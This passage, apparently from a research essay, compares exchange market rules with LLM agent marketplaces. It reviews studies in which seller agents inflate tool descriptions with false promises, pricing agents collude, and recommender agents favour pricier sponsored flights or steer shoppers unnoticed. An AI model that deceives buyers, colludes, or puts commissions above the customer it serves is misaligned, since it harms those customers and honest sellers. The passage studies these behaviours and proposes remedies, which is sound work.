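Aldridge treats LLM agents as the latest stage of the automation that began with electronic order books. She argues that if a market's rules can produce good results when traders bid at random, the rules matter even more when the traders are software with unclear objectives. Karten and colleagues also discuss earlier trading algorithms, but their LLM sellers failed differently. The LLM sellers undercut one another to ruin, whereas Q-learning programs had learned to collude, so different kinds of agents can fail in opposite ways.

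The argument for carrying the lessons over has four premises:

1. Agents, or the people who configure and select them, move towards whatever the rules pay for.
2. The rules pay for a measurable stand-in, such as a posted order or a first reply, and not for the service the marketplace wants.
3. The stand-in is cheap to produce without the service.
4. Other agents act on the stand-in.

If all four hold, strategies that produce only the stand-in should appear, and should last until somebody changes the rule.

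The Korean spoofers fit this description. Their distant bids inflated the published total of orders at almost no risk, until the exchange stopped publishing that total. On Chi-X, a maker received the rebate only when somebody traded against its order, so it had to provide liquidity to earn the rebate. The argument therefore predicts mostly ordinary market making on Chi-X, which is consistent with the evidence from there.

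### Will agents do what pays?

Developers train LLM agents to be honest and helpful, so the agents may decline to use a profitable trick. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toolflation*, using markets where agents sold data tools to other agents. Ten real tools competed to answer 360 questions about Amazon products, and ten others did the same for Instagram accounts. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which questions each one could answer. Buyers saw only a description of up to 300 characters for each tool. Seller agents could rewrite the descriptions before each of 19 rounds, and their only instruction was to get their tool selected more often.

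With all five seller models, the tool descriptions ended up promising more data that the tools usually failed to return. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions contained an average of 0.4 such promises. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The incentive was the same for every model, so the smaller increases with the first four came from the models and the software that runs them.

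However, vendors choose the model their seller runs on. Tools that could answer almost nothing were chosen at most 18 times out of 7,200 in any market with restrained sellers, but between 867 and 1,926 times in the Gemini markets. The vendor of a useless tool would therefore have reason to prefer a less restrained seller. But all ten sellers in each market ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much one vendor would gain by switching models.

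Operators can also instruct or retrain an agent. Telling the Gemini sellers that revenue depended entirely on being selected made them exaggerate more, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed restrained when told the same thing. El and Zou, cited by Tang and colleagues, found that models became more deceptive when trained to win sales or votes. LLM agents are not usually trained for profit this way today, but a firm that pays for training will probably want it to raise sales.

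A rule change can override differences between models. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) simulated a rental market in which some sellers defended their extra fees. When the researchers replaced only the sellers' model, sellers charged no such fees 87% of the time. In six other markets, the researchers kept the original model but let a pricing tool set the fees, which raised the share of cases without extra fees from 19% to 89%.

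### Could a marketplace pay for the service itself?

Some markets for agents are designed to pay directly for quality. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses markets in which agents bid for the right to answer each prompt and earn more for better answers. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard system in which agents bid to carry out steps of a task and earn virtual money when their actions help complete it. Agents that repeatedly lose money may be removed, so the population can shift towards profitable behaviour even if no individual agent adapts.

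A group of agents built on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9% to 57% correct on a set of maths problems after practice, while a single agent built on the same model scored 51.9%. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction. A rule that rewards results can evidently improve performance when somebody can check those results.

A computer can check the answer to a maths problem, but a car owner may never learn whether a repair was necessary. If another language model grades the work, its grade becomes the new proxy for quality, and agents may learn to get high grades rather than do good work. New commercial sites may check very little. A later revision of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes sites that appeared in early 2026 and offer agents paid work, with cheap entry, limited verification and rudimentary reputation systems.

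### Are false claims cheap, and do buyers believe them?

Sellers in the tool markets faced no penalty for false claims, and whether those claims hurt buyers depended on how much the sellers exaggerated. With the four restrained models, buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below where it started, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets. Longer lists of data fields helped buyers choose between tools that worked.

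The Gemini sellers copied the most popular descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. Buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61–79% of the time. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. The best tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%, so an honest vendor with a good product would lose along with the buyers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform, which can observe the tools running, should publish what each one actually returns. This would work much like the Korean display change, because false claims would stop influencing buyers.

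Ratings can mislead buyers too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reviews the ABxLab experiment, in which changes to ratings, product order and short persuasive texts shifted LLM shoppers' choices by large and predictable amounts.

Another remedy is to make false claims expensive. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran markets of GPT-4o agents in which the platform fixed the prices. A seller made $4 on a good product sold honestly and $6 on a poor product sold as a good one. In one version of the market, only ratings discouraged lying. In the other, a seller could also stake $8 on a claim of high quality, which a buyer could challenge for $1. The expected profit from a staked lie is then:

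**$6 − $8 × chance of a challenge**

Lying earns more than selling a good product honestly only if buyers challenge fewer than a quarter of such claims. The stakes reduced misrepresented sales from an average of 46 per run to 14, and total sales rose from 357 to 462.

Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times, with a model that is now old. When they sent sellers messages about rising platform fees, misrepresentation disappeared in the staked market, but when the messages were about a price war, it was nearly as common as with ratings alone. The fee messages didn't change what sellers paid, so they don't test the effect of fees themselves.

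### Slow agents can still race

Speed matters only relative to rivals, so it can decide trades between LLM agents that may take seconds to reply, just as millionths of a second decide races on the London exchange. If a buyer takes the first offer, a seller who answers in two seconds beats one who answers in five. Bansal and colleagues estimate that first-proposal bias made response speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality in their marketplace.

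The more important difference is that an exchange's rules require it to fill the earlier order first, whereas the buyers' agents in that marketplace were free to wait. A better model could therefore end the race without a rule change.

### Persuasion, purpose and shared mistakes

An order on an exchange contains little more than a price and a quantity, but LLM agents can also argue for what they offer. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose from e-books, a fifth of which were sponsored. People who used an LLM interface chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for those who used ordinary search. Most of the LLM users didn't notice they were being steered.

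An agent can also persuade by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 simulated shopping cases. An LLM chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after a question targeted to favour that product. The targeted question made 12 of the choices worse and none better.

Words seem to matter less when agents bargain over numbers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents negotiating supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time when they could send messages and 96.4% when they could make only numerical offers. Markets for standard goods may therefore resemble exchanges more closely than markets where buyers rely on descriptions do.

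LLM agents can also read why a rule exists, whereas a trading program that earns a rebate has no information about why the exchange pays it. In the tool markets, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned was enough to make the Gemini sellers restrained. Exchanges never had such a simple remedy. But it may be unreliable, because vendors write the instructions, and Tang and colleagues cite another study in which merchant agents made false claims even when told to be honest.

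Changing LLM sellers' payoffs seems to curb collusion more than explaining the rule against it. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers that charged more than the competitive price. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Deducting the expected damages for collusion from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor had the largest effect. Garra considers this evidence preliminary.

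Finally, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In Ezaki and colleagues' study, for example, freight agents crowded onto one carrier on the first day. The rules still mattered, because capacity limits spread the demand out within days, but random traders would not have caused the crowding.

Some lessons about market rules may even reverse for LLM agents. Q-learning programs colluded most reliably when they could see a rival's current price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that LLM agents' prices ranged from nearly monopolistic to competitive, depending on how the agents were set up. In some of the competitive set-ups, agents saw rivals' prices along with a summary of past prices. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so visible prices may not explain the competition, but an exchange cannot safely assume that its experience with disclosure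 will apply to LLM agents.

### A commission for choosing the worse flight

The profit line for market makers needs only small changes to describe a company whose agent recommends products:

**operator's profit per sale = booking fee + commission − expected loss of future business − (messages × price per message)**

The booking fee takes the place of the half-spread, the commission that of the rebate, and the lost business that of adverse selection.

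Suppose a customer can choose between two flights with similar schedules, one for $600 and one for $1,350. The operator earns a $10 booking fee on either, and the more expensive airline also pays a commission. There is a one-in-five chance that a customer sent to the expensive flight finds out and leaves, which would cost the operator $400 in future profit, or $80 on average. Each booking takes ten messages at one cent each. The operator's profits, in dollars, are:

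| Recommendation | Booking fee | Commission | Lost business | Messages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper flight | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | **9.90** |
| Expensive flight, 1% commission | 10.00 | 13.50 | −80.00 | −0.10 | **−56.60** |
| Expensive flight, 10% commission | 10.00 | 135.00 | −80.00 | −0.10 | **64.90** |
| Expensive flight, 20% commission | 10.00 | 270.00 | −80.00 | −0.10 | **199.90** |

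Recommending the worse flight becomes profitable for the operator at a commission of about 6%. At 10%, the operator gains $55 at a cost of $750 to the customer. The message charge is far too small to affect the choice.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models with a similar choice. The instructions suggested favouring sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Few models responded consistently to changes in the size of the commission.

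*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 71 | 78 | 93 |
| 10% | 10 | 70 | 84 | 88 |
| 20% | 10 | 71 | 82 | 90 |

Changing the commission never moved the rate by more than six points, while making the customer rich moved it by about 80. An operator following the profit line would have switched flights between the first two rows. The model had no such reason to switch because it doesn't receive the commission, just as an investor who pays a flat brokerage fee doesn't receive the exchange's rebate. Some of the brokers who did receive rebates appeared to follow them, so the corresponding prediction is that some operators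 will follow commissions.

Operators can influence how often an LLM agent recommends a sponsored product through the instructions they give it and the model they choose. In Maier and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time by default, 26% when told to serve only the customer and 47% when told to serve only the website. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often recommended it over 90% of the time even when told to put the customer first, while Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended it much less often whatever the instruction. An operator who wanted commissions could therefore pick a model that favours sponsored products, though neither study shows that operators do this.

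TourMart comes closer to measuring the harm from a particular deployment. Liu had one model write travel recommendations after being told it was selling for commission. A second model, acting for the traveller, rated how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent each offer seemed. A fixed formula then combined those ratings with the trip's value and price to decide whether the traveller accepted. In 143 borderline cases, the sales messages produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 than a list of facts. Some of that increase might come from ordinary salesmanship rather than the commission, because the study didn't compare these messages with sales messages written without a commission.

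Some tools that agents use already contain affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission when somebody buys. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents call outside software. In November 2026, it found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 openly accessible servers. Advertising could be more common on servers that require a login. The servers' own operators had inserted at least 54% of the ads, mostly as affiliate links. An operator can attach such a link to a result it would have shown anyway, so the link alone doesn't prove that the commission distorted the choice of result.

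Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Customers see the ads only through the model, which may leave out a label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose giving each ad a standard field that the customer's software could display regardless of what the model writes.

Customers can also protect themselves. When Maier and colleagues added a request for a neutral comparison table, followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, the share of sponsored recommendations from ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table itself may have contributed little to this drop, because the request also told the models to choose the cheapest acceptable flight.

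### What to expect under five rules

The predictions below assume that operators can eventually adjust their agents, because an operator whose model does not respond to a payment today may use a different one next year.

| Rule | What happened on exchanges | What to expect among LLM agents | Seen so far? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free messages | Very high cancellation rates, largely consistent with honest quoting, and some bursts of unclear purpose | Mass enquiries and offers, mostly harmless, with some flooding to waste others' attention | **Untested** as an effect of price; attackers instructed to do damage did flood one simulated market | Traffic stays the same after messages start to cost money |
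| First-reply advantage | Firms spent heavily on small gains in speed | Sellers hurry their replies at the expense of quality | Buyers' bias: yes. Sellers' response: **untested** | Buyers choose the same offer in any order of arrival, or sellers don't speed up when speed pays |
| Commissions paid to the agent's side | Some brokers appeared to send orders where rebates were highest | Operators choose prompts and models that favour suppliers who pay more | Models favour sponsors but mostly ignore the size of the commission. Operators' response: **untested** | Operators with a free choice of prompt and model don't favour suppliers who pay more |
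| Public counts of interest or ratings | Korean spoofers inflated the published total of orders, and did so less once it disappeared | Inflated claims, fake reviews and fresh identities, but fewer where claims are checked | Yes, in simulations, with large differences between models | Sellers stay honest even when vendors select them for sales, or buyers ignore unverified signals |
| Complex listing options | Order types multiplied, and firms that understood them gained an advantage | Sellers add fees and conditions that weaker buyers' agents misjudge | **Untested**: sellers' use of fees varies by model, but the number of options has not been isolated | More options leave buyers' total costs unchanged, even for buyers with weak agents |

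The prediction about complex options is the least certain. An LLM agent can read fifty pages of conditions in seconds, unlike a retail investor facing 133 order types, so complexity may give sellers less of an advantage over agents than it gave trading firms over retail investors.

No published experiment seems to vary the price of a message among LLM agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether agents that search on everyone's behalf could cause enough congestion to cancel the savings from cheaper search, and leaves the question open. A good test would introduce a charge in some markets but not in others, remove it later, and record both traffic and purchases. If traffic fell and buyers did just as well, the extra messages were probably waste. If buyers did worse, the charge had discouraged useful enquiries, just as message fees can discourage market makers in quiet stocks. Operators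 would also need to be able to change their agents' instructions between rounds. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't know about the charge, or doesn't care who pays it, would keep sending messages, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the price has no effect.
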